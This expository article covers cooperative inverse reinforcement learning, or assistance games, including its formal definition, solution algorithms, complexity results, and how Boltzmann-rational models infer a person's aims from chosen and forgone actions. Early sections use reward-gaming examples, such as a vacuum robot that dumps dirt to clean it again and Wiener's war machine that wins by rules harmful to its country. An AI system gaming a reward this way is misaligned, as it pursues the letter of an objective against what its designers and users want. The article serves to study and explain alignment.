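# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of modelling what other people would perceive

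## The problem of learning what people want

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. It describes a game, also commonly called an assistance game, in which a human and a machine receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. The machine has to work out the human's aims from what the human does, so the human has a reason to make those aims easy to read. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California at Berkeley introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

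"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a formal statement of the value alignment problem, which is how to build an autonomous system whose actions add to what the people around it value. This would be mostly an engineering problem if people could write down their values completely and correctly, but they can't.

### Why a written objective goes wrong

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener worried that a machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, by which time criticism is too late to be useful. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum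 productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win by those rules in a way that destroys the country.

Wiener warned that people had better be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open their paper with that sentence but cut the clause that gives his reason: the machine's action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the data to intervene before it is over. The clause limits the warning to machines that people can't correct in time. A wrong objective in a slow machine that someone is watching is a nuisance, but the owner can correct it. Wiener's less famous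 preceding sentence is closer to CIRL. He wrote that when two agencies foreign to each other pursue a common purpose, and communication between them about that purpose is incomplete, one must expect unsatisfactory results.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again, for as long as it runs. The robot has not malfunctioned. The reward seems reasonable, but it is for the act of cleaning, when the designer wanted a clean floor.

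Employers also face this problem, which economists call the principal–agent problem. A principal sets incentives for an agent, and the agent follows the incentives rather than the intention behind them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see a large difference between employees, who have desires of their own, and machines, whose misalignment they attribute entirely to the machine not knowing what its designer knows. On their account, anyone who could state the correct reward function could program it in. That is a strong assumption for systems whose behaviour comes from training, because stating an objective and getting a system to pursue it are separate problems, and CIRL addresses the first.

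### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each situation, or to each action in a situation, with higher numbers for better ones. Chess has an easy one (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but most tasks don't. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, tasks with no obvious formula. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) attempts a reward function for a car joining a busy motorway. It gives +1 whenever an action brings the speeds of two cars closer together near the junction, and −1 when it drives them apart. This captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, and each omission requires another round of tuning.

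To say what a reward function implies for behaviour, one needs a model of the world in which the behaviour takes place. The usual one is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how things got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take given what the agent has observed, such as "if the floor is dirty, clean it; otherwise wait". The value of a policy π is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect to collect:

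V(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

The vacuum robot can be modelled as a small MDP in which the floor is clean or dirty and the robot can clean, dump or wait. Suppose the floor starts dirty, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot earns 1 each time it cleans up dirt. A robot that cleans once and then waits collects 1 in total, while one that alternates between cleaning and dumping collects 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.3. If the robot instead earns 1 for every step that ends with a clean floor, cleaning once and waiting collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10, while alternating still collects about 5.3. This change fixes the problem in the toy world, but in a real house the same reward would favour locking the family out of the kitchen to keep the floor clean, if the robot could lock doors.

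An MDP assumes that the agent can see the state, but often part of the state is hidden. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case by giving the agent only observations that depend on the state. For example, a parent must decide whether to feed a baby without knowing whether it is hungry, and can hear only whether it cries.

The parent can have a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states. An agent with a Bayesian belief updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose the parent starts with a probability of 0.3 that the baby is hungry, and knows that a hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a fed one 20%. The probability that the baby is hungry and crying is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it is fed and crying is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the baby cries, the parent's new probability of hunger is therefore 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14),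 or about 0.63. In a POMDP, the belief plays the role that the state plays in an MDP, so a policy can choose actions based on the belief alone. Some actions are then useful only for the information they provide, so checking when the baby last ate may be the best action even though it doesn't feed the baby.

The hidden part of the state can be what somebody wants rather than a physical fact. In CIRL, a reward parameter θ, which the machine cannot observe, determines the human's reward function. For a machine in a kitchen, θ might be how strongly a person prefers coffee to tea. The machine keeps a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the person.

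### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds, by trial and error, a policy that achieves high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from behaviour the reward function that best explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to Arora and Doshi, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand, and he argued that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does. A small change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless, even though the reward function behind it still applies.

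Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and derived three methods for picking one of them. Two of the methods need the entire policy. The third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which are records of the states a person passed through and what they did in each, and these are all that someone watching a real person has.

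In the standard set-up the learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward. To keep the search manageable, it often assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

For a driver, the features φ might be speed, distance to the next car and harshness of braking, and the weights w describe how the driver trades them off against each other. The learner guesses some weights, computes how a driver with those weights would behave, compares this with the recorded behaviour and adjusts the weights. Somebody still has to choose the features, which is much of the original problem of writing down the objective.

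*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes IRL as first recovering the reward, then training a policy that is optimal for it. By contrast, a program that imitates a driver learns which action goes with which situation, and has little to guide it in a new one. IRL has worked in practice. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers learned an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a reward function with 360 million parameters, learned from 110 million trips, captures how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Rawat and Rust report an improvement of 16 to 24% in route quality.

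Ng and Russell also found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that persists. A function that gives zero reward to everything fits any behaviour, since no action is worse than any other. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they proposed the heuristic of preferring the reward function under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from the alternatives. This selects a reward function, though not necessarily the person's true one. The whole approach is limited by how far behaviour can determine rewards.

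### Coffee, and the limits of watching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in a seemingly simple plan for using IRL to achieve value alignment. In this plan, the machine watches people, learns their reward function and acts on it.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates the first problem with coffee. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that they want coffee, and an IRL algorithm can learn this. If the machine then adopts the reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Adopting the reward function did no harm in the helicopter case, because the machine replaced the pilot and only needed to fly well. But an assistant is there to help the person, who would still have no coffee. The solution is easy to state. The machine's objective should always be to maximise reward for the human, and learning about the human only makes it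 better at this.

The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts optimally, or nearly so, as if nobody were watching. But someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher of coffee-making. They don't open the cupboard with the spare beans, because today's jar is full, and they don't warn against leaving the pot on the hotplate, because they never leave it there themselves. A good teacher would open the cupboard and explain about the pot. The machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee itself and get it wrong. Standard IRL allows none of this, because the machine only observes. If the person does walk over to show it the spare beans, an algorithm that treats every step as efficient pursuit of the person's own reward has to conclude that the person likes visiting that cupboard.

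Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore proposed including the person in the problem as a second player, who shares the reward and can gain by teaching. This seems a reasonable description of what people do with apprentices. However, the machine needs a much richer model of the person than inverse reinforcement learning required, because the person may now act to inform the machine as well as to achieve a goal directly.

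### Modelling another mind

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and perceptions to other people, including beliefs one knows to be false. For example, someone who knows that a coffee tin is empty can explain why a colleague walks over to it by inferring that the colleague thinks it is full.

A generative model is an agent's probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce what it senses. The parent's two figures, an 80% chance of crying when hungry and 20% when fed, are a generative model of crying. They give the probability of a cry for each cause, and the parent can use them with Bayes' rule to infer from a cry how probable hunger is. The causes can include other agents. In a generative model of the colleague, thirst and a belief about the tin would produce a walk across the kitchen, and an observer who sees the walk could use the model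 to infer both.

Active inference is a neuroscience framework that Karl Friston and others developed as an account of the brain. An agent uses both perception and action to make its observations fit its generative model. Through perception it revises its beliefs about hidden causes, and through action it changes what there is to observe. The model represents preferences as expectations by assigning high probability to the observations that the agent prefers. These expectations are not forecasts, so a body that "expects" to be warm will shiver or look for a coat when it is cold. The logarithm of the probability plays the role of reward in an MDP, so an agent that gives warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1 values warmth more than cold by ln 9, or about 2.2 units. The agent chooses between plans using a score called expected free energy, which also counts the uncertainty that a plan would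 leave.

Suppose that while a person is out, a machine in the kitchen sees someone else move the coffee from the left cupboard to the right one and put tea in its place. The person comes back and opens the left cupboard. If the machine explains this action by what the cupboards actually contain, it will conclude that the person wants tea.

To help this person, the machine has to do three things. First, it has to infer their goal from the action they took and the ones they passed over. Second, it has to simulate their viewpoint: what they saw before they left, what they believe now, and what they would have expected to find behind each door. The original CIRL game does not require this, because both players observe the same state of the world. Third, it has to reach a shared model with the person. Even if the machine correctly infers that the person wants coffee, the person still has a false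 picture of the kitchen and may not know why the machine is heading for the other cupboard. The two can work together only once their models of the goal, the kitchen and each other agree well enough for each to predict what the other will do.

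## The cooperative game and how it is solved

A CIRL game is simpler than the kitchen with the swapped cupboards, because the only hidden fact is what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by its parts:

M = ⟨ S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩

The experiments in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) use a cooking game that gives each symbol a concrete meaning. A human and a machine prepare a meal together. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat and two tomatoes), and the machine doesn't know which.

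- S is the set of world states. A state records how much of each ingredient is ready.
- A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the machine. Each can prepare one unit of one ingredient or do nothing, so each has four actions.
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) is the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions. In the kitchen, the new units are simply added to the old ones.
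- Θ is the set of values that the reward parameter θ can take, here the two recipes.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward, which both players receive. It is 1 if they make the meal that θ specifies and 0 otherwise.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior, a joint probability distribution over opening states and values of θ. Because it is joint, the opening state can itself be evidence: a kitchen full of tomatoes may make soup more probable.
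- γ is the discount factor.

Before play begins, a draw from P₀ sets the opening state and θ, and only the human sees θ. In each round, both players look at the current state and choose an action. Each then sees what the other did, both receive the reward, and T determines the next state. A human who wants soup might prepare tomatoes while the machine prepares meat, which both recipes need. The machine sees the tomatoes and raises its probability that the human wants soup before the next round.

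The machine receives the reward but doesn't observe its value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the machine's policy as a function of past states and actions only, so it can't infer θ by trying actions and observing the rewards. It has to learn from the human, whose policy may depend on θ as well as on past states and actions. An optimal policy pair (π_H, π_R) has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over the prior.

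### What the game assumes

θ stays fixed for the whole game, so the person can't go off soup halfway through. The human knows θ exactly, which excludes anyone who is still finding out what they like. Both players observe the same state and each other's actions, and both know the prior.

The human's side of the game depends on the shared prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that this prior allows either player to compute the machine's current belief under any given human policy. If the machine started at even odds, for example, the human must know this to work out how far a tomato will shift its belief, and to choose actions with that in mind.

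The definition allows the human to speak, since an utterance can be an action. Malik and colleagues exclude speech from their kitchen example to imitate the trouble people have in stating what they want. If the human had an unambiguous action for each value of θ and could take it without penalty, the machine would know θ after one round.

The reward function doesn't mention teaching or learning either. The incentive for both comes from the shared reward alone.

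### Earlier models with a hidden goal

Models of a helper that doesn't know the goal are older than CIRL. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), by Fern, Natarajan, Judah and Tadepalli, describes one in which the goal is a hidden part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count it as a special case of CIRL where θ picks out a goal state, but with a different treatment of the human. Fern and colleagues model the human as part of the environment, so the human's actions are evidence about the goal, much as a cry is evidence about hunger, and the helper's problem is an ordinary POMDP. In CIRL the human is a second decision-maker, and a solution has to specify the human's policy as well as the machine's. Only this second kind of model can represent a person who makes the tomatoes first because of what the machine will conclude from that choice.

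Later work has often kept the simpler structure. *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, splits the state into a world that both agents see and a goal that the helper must infer from the other agent's past actions. The helper earns a reward when the goal is met, minus the cost of its own action. NOPA's formal definition also allows the goal to change over time, whereas CIRL's θ is fixed. Planning with a fixed model of the human takes much less computation than solving for two planners who know different things.

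### Why two planners are harder than one

A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, is a problem in which several agents share a reward but make different observations. A CIRL game is one, because the human observes θ and the machine doesn't. When the number of time steps is limited, an algorithm can solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size. POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so they probably have no polynomial-time algorithm, although known exact methods solve them in exponential time. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems for which a computer could guess a solution and check it in exponential time. They therefore have no polynomial-time algorithm, and most likely need doubly exponential time in the worst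 case. If exponential time means 2⁵ = 32 steps for a small problem, doubly exponential time means 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The environment picks two squares of a very large grid at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its own square without knowing which square the other saw, and the team loses a point if the two tiles could not both belong to one legal tiling. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same complete and legal tiling of the grid. Solving this short game therefore requires solving a huge puzzle, because each agent's tile must fit with the other's whichever square the other saw.

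The human in a CIRL game has one private observation, θ, made at the start, and the machine has none. This makes the game much easier to solve than the general case.

### One planner in place of two

In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) showed how to replace several agents with an imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees only the information that all the agents share. It gives each agent a rule for turning private information into an action, and the agent applies that rule to what it privately knows.

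Their smallest example has two agents who each see one shared bit and one private bit, and must each choose a bit. A strategy assigns a choice to each of the four combinations of bits an agent can see, so each agent has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator sees the shared bit first, so each agent needs a rule only for its private bit. This leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared bit, and searching the two cases separately takes 16 + 16 = 32 comparisons.

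Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this to CIRL. Their first theorem shows that every CIRL game has an equivalent single-agent POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, one for each combination of world state and reward parameter. A game with 100 world states and 10 values of θ becomes a POMDP with 1,000 hidden states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator's hidden state also has to include everything that each agent has privately observed. If one agent has made 20 private observations with two possible values each, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences for that agent alone.

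In each round, the coordinator of a CIRL game chooses an action for the machine and a decision rule for the human, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why the best coordinator does exactly as well as the best pair of human and machine policies. The human and the machine can each simulate the coordinator, since it uses only information they both have, and carry out their own part of its choice. The coordinator can also reproduce any pair of policies by using the human's policy, for the history so far, as the decision rule.

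The machine now needs little memory. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator and the machine are uncertain about the same thing, θ. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ (and, for the human, on θ itself). The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, so if the counter holds one meat and one bread and the machine gives soup a probability of 0.7, it doesn't matter who made the bread or when.

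The remaining difficulty is the number of choices open to the coordinator. A decision rule assigns a human action to every value of θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and each can be paired with any machine action. In the cooking game this gives 4² × 4 = 64 joint decisions per round (Hadfield-Menell's thesis prints 32, but its formula gives 64). With 5 human actions, 10 values of θ and 5 machine actions, there are 5¹⁰ × 5 = 48,828,125. An eleventh value of θ would multiply that by five. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the reduced problem "may still be very challenging", and in practice their theorem allowed exact solutions only for tiny games.

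### Removing the exponential factor

Malik and colleagues removed the decision rules without going back to treating the human as part of the environment. To do this, they had to deal with a circular dependency. A POMDP algorithm requires the probability of each observation, which here is a human action. A human who plans ahead chooses actions based on how the machine will respond, so these probabilities depend on the machine's plan, which the algorithm is meant to find.

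Their solution relies on the fact that value iteration, a standard method, builds conditional plans backwards from the last round. A conditional plan σ = (a_R, v) specifies the machine's current action a_R and, for every action a_H that the human might take, the plan v(a_H) to follow afterwards. For each plan, the algorithm stores an α-vector, which lists the plan's value in each hidden state. So when the algorithm evaluates a plan for a given round, it already has the machine's response to each human action and the value of that response.

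The update for one plan then runs as follows, with s standing for a hidden state, that is, a world state together with a value of θ:

1. For each human action, compute its value to a human who knows θ:
   Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_s′ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) · α_v(a_H)(s′)
2. Assume that the human takes the best action, and store the result:
   α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a_H of Q_H(s, a_H, σ)
3. Once all the plans have values, weight each plan's α-vector by the machine's belief and choose the plan with the highest total.

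The first step is valid because the human in CIRL knows the true hidden state, so the human's value for a plan is one entry of the α-vector, as Hadfield-Menell proves in the thesis. In a general Dec-POMDP, an agent instead estimates a plan's value by averaging over hidden states, weighted by a belief that the other agents can't see.

A variant of the cooking game shows the saving. Suppose a sandwich takes one meat and three bread, soup takes one meat and three tomatoes, and there are two rounds without discounting. The plan under evaluation has the machine make meat first, then copy the human if the human made bread or tomatoes, and make bread otherwise. If the human plays the second round as well as possible, the human's first action has these values:

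| Human's first action | Machine's second action | Value if θ is sandwich | Value if θ is soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Bread | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | Bread | 0 | 0 |

The best entry in each value column is 1, so the plan's α-vector is (1, 1) and its value at even odds is 1. If the machine made meat and then always bread, a human who wanted soup could add only two tomatoes. That plan would be worth (1, 0), or 0.5 at even odds, so the machine should copy.

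A coordinator would have checked all 16 decision rules. The modified update uses eight values, because when the machine's plan is held fixed, the best action for one recipe does not depend on the best action for the other. With five human actions and ten values of θ, the update uses 50 values per plan and world state, compared with the coordinator's 9,765,625 rules. The number of choices the algorithm has to search in each round falls from 48,828,125 to the machine's own 5.

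The reduction compounds with each round of look-ahead. In the two-round kitchen, the machine has 4 × 4⁴ = 1,024 conditional plans, since it needs a second action for each of four human actions. The coordinator has 64 × 64⁴, or about 1.07 billion. Malik and colleagues proved that their update still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory needed for one step of value iteration by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

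The same change makes it possible to drop the assumption that the human always chooses the best action. In place of the maximum in step 2, the algorithm can take an average over human actions, weighted by any rule π_H that turns the values Q_H into probabilities. A common rule is

π_H(a_H) ∝ exp(β · Q_H(s, a_H, σ))

where the rationality parameter β says how strongly the person favours better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choice approaches perfection. In the table above, a human with β = 2 who wants a sandwich starts with bread with probability e² / (e² + 3), or about 0.71. If the second round goes perfectly, the plan is then worth 0.71 instead of 1. The human still has to know how the machine will respond, and the designer still has to supply β and the rule.

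### How much faster, and how much better

Malik and colleagues first compared the standard and the modified update inside exact value iteration, with two ingredients and a growing number of recipes.

| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 394.546 | 0.111 |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.158 |
| 5 | out of memory | 0.219 |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.307 |

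With three recipes, the modified version was about 3,500 times faster than the standard version, which exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory with four or more. Both versions handled extra ingredients worse than extra recipes. With three ingredients, the standard version had found no solution after two hours, while the modified version took five seconds.

Larger games need approximate methods. Point-based value iteration computes values only for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour and five ingredients, it found a plan worth 0 with the standard update. With the modified update, it reached the maximum of 0.9025 for five, six and seven ingredients. The benefit was less clear for POMCP, which estimates values from random simulated games. With four recipes and four ingredients, POMCP averaged 0.631 after 30,000 samples with the modified update and 0.429 without it, but the reported spreads (0.221 and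 0.183) are large enough to overlap. With six or seven ingredients, only the modified version solved the game within 30,000 samples. One of the games had around 10¹⁰ states, which is large for a POMDP but far fewer than a real kitchen would have.

Malik and colleagues used their solutions to compare the cooperative game with ordinary IRL, where the human cooks as if alone. In simulation, the optimal CIRL pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half of the time. The CIRL pair did better because the human chose actions to be informative.

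They then paired simulated humans of each kind with machines trained to expect either kind, in a game with three ingredients and four recipes. Averaged over the machines, humans who followed the CIRL solution got the right meal 94% of the time when perfectly rational and 91% when noisy. Humans who cooked as if alone got it 70% of the time when rational and 41% when noisy. The machine's training made much less difference, with averages between 66% and 77%, so most of the benefit in this game came from the human's half of the policy pair. A machine trained to expect a rational human who ignored it still succeeded every time with a rational human who was teaching it.

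So it matters whether real people behave this way. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 participants cooked with a CIRL-trained and an IRL-trained virtual robot for two rounds at a time. Across all the tasks, the CIRL robot's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer", so their preference may partly reflect the labels. Ten of the participants also had technical backgrounds. Malik and colleagues call the study both "very preliminary" and "strong evidence", and the first description fits better.

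Even without the exponential factor, CIRL was still too slow for a machine to solve while it works. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described planning over beliefs as intractable at run time. They identified a class of "action-separable" games that can be solved without this planning. In these games, the human has a different best action for each value of θ, and when the human takes it, the team does as well as it would if the machine had known θ from the start.

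The algorithm first works out how a machine would respond to each human action if it assumed the human was working alone. Given those responses, it then finds the human's best action for each possible goal θ. If no action is best for two values of θ and none sacrifices any reward, the machine can infer the goal from a single human action, and the rest is ordinary planning with a known reward. The computation grows with |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, which is 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 in the example with 48,828,125 joint decisions. The guarantee holds for perfectly rational players. The demonstration is a block-building task with two target shapes and two possible placements. Games in which one action is best for several goals are still unsolved.

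### What an optimal pair leaves out

Value iteration, with either update, computes both players' policies together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result as the best that the human and the machine can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They call it "clearly infeasible" to program both players with such a policy. They also distinguish finding an optimal pair of policies from solving the game in practice, where two independent agents would have to arrive at matching policies by themselves. They left this coordination problem to future work.

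Miscoordination can arise even in a very small game. Suppose a person wants coffee or tea with equal probability, and can only tap the left or the right side of the counter before the machine pours. One optimal pair of policies uses left for coffee and right for tea, and another uses the reverse. Either pair delivers the right drink every time, but if the person follows one and the machine follows the other, the drink is always wrong.

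Nayyar and colleagues note that improving one agent's strategy at a time, until no agent can gain by changing alone, does not always lead to the best joint strategy. Hadfield-Menell proves that the same failure can occur in CIRL games. In the tapping game, if the person taps at random and the machine ignores the taps, neither can do better by changing alone, and the person gets the right drink half of the time.

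## Inferring an intention from the actions a person takes and does not take

A tap on the counter helps the machine only if both players already share an understanding of what it means. Most actions need no such understanding, because they are useful to the person anyway. Someone who wants coffee walks towards it, and the machine can infer the wish from the walk if it has a model of how wishes lead to actions.

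The machine makes this inference with Bayes' rule. If it starts with the belief P(θ) and sees the person take action a, its new belief is

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′. The term P(a | θ) is the likelihood, meaning the probability that a person with reward parameter θ would take this action. For the crying baby the likelihoods were two fixed numbers. For a person who is choosing between options, they usually come from the rule for imperfect humans in the cooking game, known as the softmax rule. With its denominator written out, it is:

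P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′; θ))

Q(a; θ) is the value, to a person with parameter θ, of taking action a now and acting well afterwards. The rule has the same form as Boltzmann's formula for the energies of particles in a gas, so researchers call people who follow it Boltzmann-rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes it as the most popular stochastic model in reward inference.

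The numerator concerns the action the person took. The denominator adds up every action a′ she could have taken, nearly all of which never happened. The machine therefore can't interpret even one step without making counterfactual assumptions about what else she might have done and how good it would have been for her under each possible aim.

### A left turn in a corridor

Suppose a person reaches the end of a corridor and turns left. She wants coffee or tea, the machine gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. The café on the left has better coffee and the one on the right has better tea. For someone who wants coffee, going left is worth 2 and going right is worth 1. For someone who wants tea, these values are reversed.

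- If she wants coffee, she turns left with probability e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / 10.11, or 0.73.
- If she wants tea, she turns left with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e²) = 2.72 / 10.11, or 0.27.

The even prior cancels out, and the probability that she wants coffee is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27), or 73%.

Now there is a coffee machine a few steps away from her. It is worth 4 if she wants coffee and 0 if she wants tea. She ignores it and turns left as before.

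- If she wants coffee, the probability of a left turn is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁴) = 7.39 / 64.70, or 0.114.
- If she wants tea, it is e¹ / (e¹ + e² + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11, or 0.245.

The probability that she wants coffee is now 0.114 / (0.114 + 0.245), or 32%. She made the same turn, and left is still better than right for a coffee drinker by the same margin. But 84% of the time a coffee drinker would have stopped at the coffee machine, and this one option that she passed over is enough to reverse the conclusion. (It should do so only if she knew the coffee machine was there.)

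Doing nothing can be informative in the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human behaviour as choices from a set of options that is often implicit. To interpret a behaviour, the machine lists the options and works out what each would lead to. For example, a person watching a robot can press the off switch or leave it alone. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to its plan being worth 2 or −2 to the person, and stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, she leaves the switch alone 88% of the time if the plan is good and 12% of the time if it is bad, so her inaction raises the probability the robot assigns to the plan being good from 50% to 88%. The paper applies the same reasoning to a row of shoes by the front door. Someone must have lined them up, and so preferred this to leaving them scattered.

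### What the rationality parameter does

The rationality parameter β controls how much the machine reads into a choice. In the corridor, a left turn gives these probabilities that the person wants coffee:

| β | Left or right only | With the coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | 32% |
| 2 | 88% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.7% |

At β = 0 the learner gains no information, because the choice is random, and at high values a single action is nearly conclusive. Jeon and colleagues show that as β grows towards infinity, the likelihood becomes a requirement that the chosen option be worth at least as much as every alternative. When there are two options, only a preference for coffee meets this requirement. Neither preference meets it once the coffee machine is present, because a perfect coffee drinker would have used the machine and a perfect tea drinker would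 have turned right, so a learner that allows no mistakes cannot explain the action.

Choices alone can't reveal β, which measures how reliably a person picks the actions they value more. If the value Q of every action doubles and β halves, all the probabilities stay the same, so a careful person with mild preferences can look exactly like a careless one with strong preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the researchers already know what the person wants. Without one, β is commonly set to 1.

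*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, both in theory and in experiments, that overestimating β is particularly harmful. In the two-way corridor, a tea drinker whose true β is 0.5 turns left 38% of the time. If she does, a machine that assumes β = 5 will put the probability that she wants coffee at 99%, when it should be 62%. Underestimating β does less damage, because the machine mostly just learns slowly.

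Using a single β for everything a person does is also crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β with the expected reliability of each piece of feedback, so that doubtful answers count for less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) does not assume that the person already knows what each option is worth to her. Its version of the softmax rule uses her current estimates of those values, which approach the true values over time, so a newcomer's first trips down the corridor may not reflect the preferences she settles on.

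The softmax rule also wrongly counts identical options separately. If two identical coffee machines stand side by side, the probability of coffee falls from 32% to 22%, although the second machine offers her nothing new. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as an alternative. These add random noise to each option's value and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. If the two coffee machines share their noise, they count as one option.

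### When the list of options is wrong

Inferring a person's intention from her choice requires an assumption about which options she considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

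The experiments used simulated grids containing lava. A simulated human demonstrated the best route in its set of possible routes, while the robot assumed a different set. Regret is the reward the robot loses compared with a robot given the true set. The median regret was zero for every kind of mismatch, so most errors did no harm. The average was much higher (2.06, with a maximum of 24.7) when each set contained routes that the other lacked and only the robot's set contained the best one. In such a case, the human's route can be the worst in the robot's set. The robot then infers that the human likes lava and long walks, when the human wants to avoid both.

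Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short. Their results support this only weakly. When the robot's list had extra routes but the human also had the best one, average regret was −0.04, a tiny benefit compared with the standard deviation of 0.49. When the best route was one of the extras, so the human didn't have it, average regret was 0.23. The corridor is like this second case if she wants coffee and hasn't noticed the coffee machine, because adding the machine to the list misleads the observer.

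### Which reward parameter to prefer

With only two drinks, the machine can compare them. When many reward functions fit the same behaviour, it needs a way to choose among them, and the main variants of IRL differ in which ones they select.

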